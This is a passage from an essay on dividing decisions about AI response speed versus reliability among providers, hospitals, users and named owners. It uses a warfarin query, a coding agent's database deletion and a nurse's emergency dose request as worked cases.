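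Halpern and colleagues tested the idea on speech recognition and image classification. About 74% of the speech requests got equally good results from all seven versions of the service. More processing improved 15% of them, made 5% worse and had no consistent effect on the rest. Choosing well between two versions therefore cut latency by 19% with a tolerance of 1%, 45% with 5% and 60% with 10%, and none of the tests exceeded its tolerance.

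The savings might be much smaller for medical questions. On the British exam, the slow path got 2.8% of answers wrong and the fast path got 5.2% wrong. A 1% tolerance on the slow path's error rate allows only about three more mistakes in 10,000 answers, so if the provider chose at random, it could send only about 12 questions in 1,000 down the fast path. To send more, it would need a confidence score that could pick out the questions both paths answer equally well.

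A tolerance is also relative to the most accurate service, so it gives no protection if that service is poor. Like the guarantees for cascades, it holds only on average and depends on future requests resembling past ones. The caller is the software's developer, so the hospital states the tolerance on behalf of patients who may never learn of it.

### Dividing the decision

No party has both the knowledge and the right incentives to hold the whole decision, so it makes sense to divide it. Three cases help test how to do that. The woman on warfarin asks a hospital's chatbot about ibuprofen. A coding agent is about to delete a database table that it takes for an old copy. A nurse asks for a drug dose while her patient is having a seizure.

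A floor for each type of task works well in the first two cases. The hospital sends questions about medicines to the slow path, and the software company requires a careful check before every deletion. If the agent picks the wrong table once in 500 deletions, at a cost of $50,000, the expected loss is $100 per deletion. A 30-second check that catches 80% of those mistakes saves an average of $80 and costs 50 cents of a programmer's time. But in the nurse's case, a floor based on topic could be fatal, because her question is also about a medicine and would go to the slow path.

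Emergencies therefore need a limit on delay as well as a minimum for reliability. The preliminary injunction is a good model because it lets a judge act quickly on limited evidence and return to the question later. For the nurse, that would mean getting the provisional fast answer described earlier, followed by a slower check.

A public rule or a contract could set the minimum effort level. A hospital's contract can require a minimum for questions about medicines and a month's notice from the provider before any change. The hospital can revise the contract as models improve, much faster than a regulator can revise a standard. But people using a free chatbot have no bargaining power, so they would depend on the public rule.

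Above the minimum set in the contract, the provider can reasonably decide how to trade reliability for speed. It knows which model is currently best, and minor questions, such as a film's release date, don't need a committee to decide how long the model should think. But the provider saves money by delivering only what it promised, so the minimum may become the norm. A hospital should therefore set the minimum at a level it would be content to get every time. The contract also has to reserve enough computing power for emergencies, because the provider can't answer quickly when its servers are full.

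Users should have more freedom to override the system when they want more care than when they want less. Asking for more seldom hurts anyone, though it can add time and expense. Asking for less is acceptable if the user understands the risk and bears the loss herself. The woman on warfarin might choose to read a provisional answer after the system warns her that it has not yet checked her other medicines. The programmer supervising the coding agent has a weaker case for reducing care, because the lost data may belong to thousands of customers. The nurse is also taking a risk on someone else's behalf, but she has the training and the duty to do so.

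The last rule is that anyone may slow the system down, but only a named person may speed it up. An earlier rule lets outside text raise the level of care but never lower it, and this one applies the same principle to people. The coding agent is the strongest example. A colleague, a monitoring program or the agent itself could pause the deletion, but only the database's owner could allow it to proceed. Repeated urgent messages from a manager would make no difference. The rule also makes good use of a model's judgement, because an uncertain model can request more time but can't skip a check.

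Careless use of the rule could kill the nurse's patient. If the nurse had to spend five minutes finding a supervisor, the delay would cost $30,000 at the $100 a second assumed earlier, about ten times as much as waiting for the slow path. The hospital has to give every nurse on duty in the emergency department the authority to choose the fast path in advance, and review its use afterwards. The right to choose the slow path also needs limits, because an attacker could use it to exhaust the budget for slow answers.

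| Case | Minimum care | Who sets it | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin question | Slow path | The hospital, within any public limit on errors | The patient, for a provisional answer to her own question |
| Deleting data | Careful check and a tested backup | The company that holds the data | The database's owner |
| Seizure | Fast answer by a deadline, then a slow check | The hospital | Any nurse on duty can skip the slow check |

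The same rule could apply inside the provider. Before a new default made serious tasks faster, a named executive would sign a statement of the expected gains and losses. In the invented example of ChatGPT's router, the executive would weigh savings of 480 hours of waiting and $1,800 of computing a day against 1,440 more wrong answers. The executive might still approve the change, since many of those answers would be about trivial things. But an auditor could later compare the estimate with shadow runs, and a regulator would know whom to ask. This would provide a version of Cooper and colleagues' visible dial without requiring officials to approve every setting.

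The decision is hardest to divide with a free chatbot, because there is no hospital between the woman and the provider. Nobody on her side can write a contract, tell from the page she is on that her question is serious, or give a pharmacist the final word. The provider would have to recognise that the question is serious and apply a floor at its own expense. In Europe the duties in Articles 12 to 15 probably don't apply, and in the United States the authorities can mostly act only after harm has occurred. For now, she depends on the default and on pressing "Think" before asking a question she may not know is dangerous.
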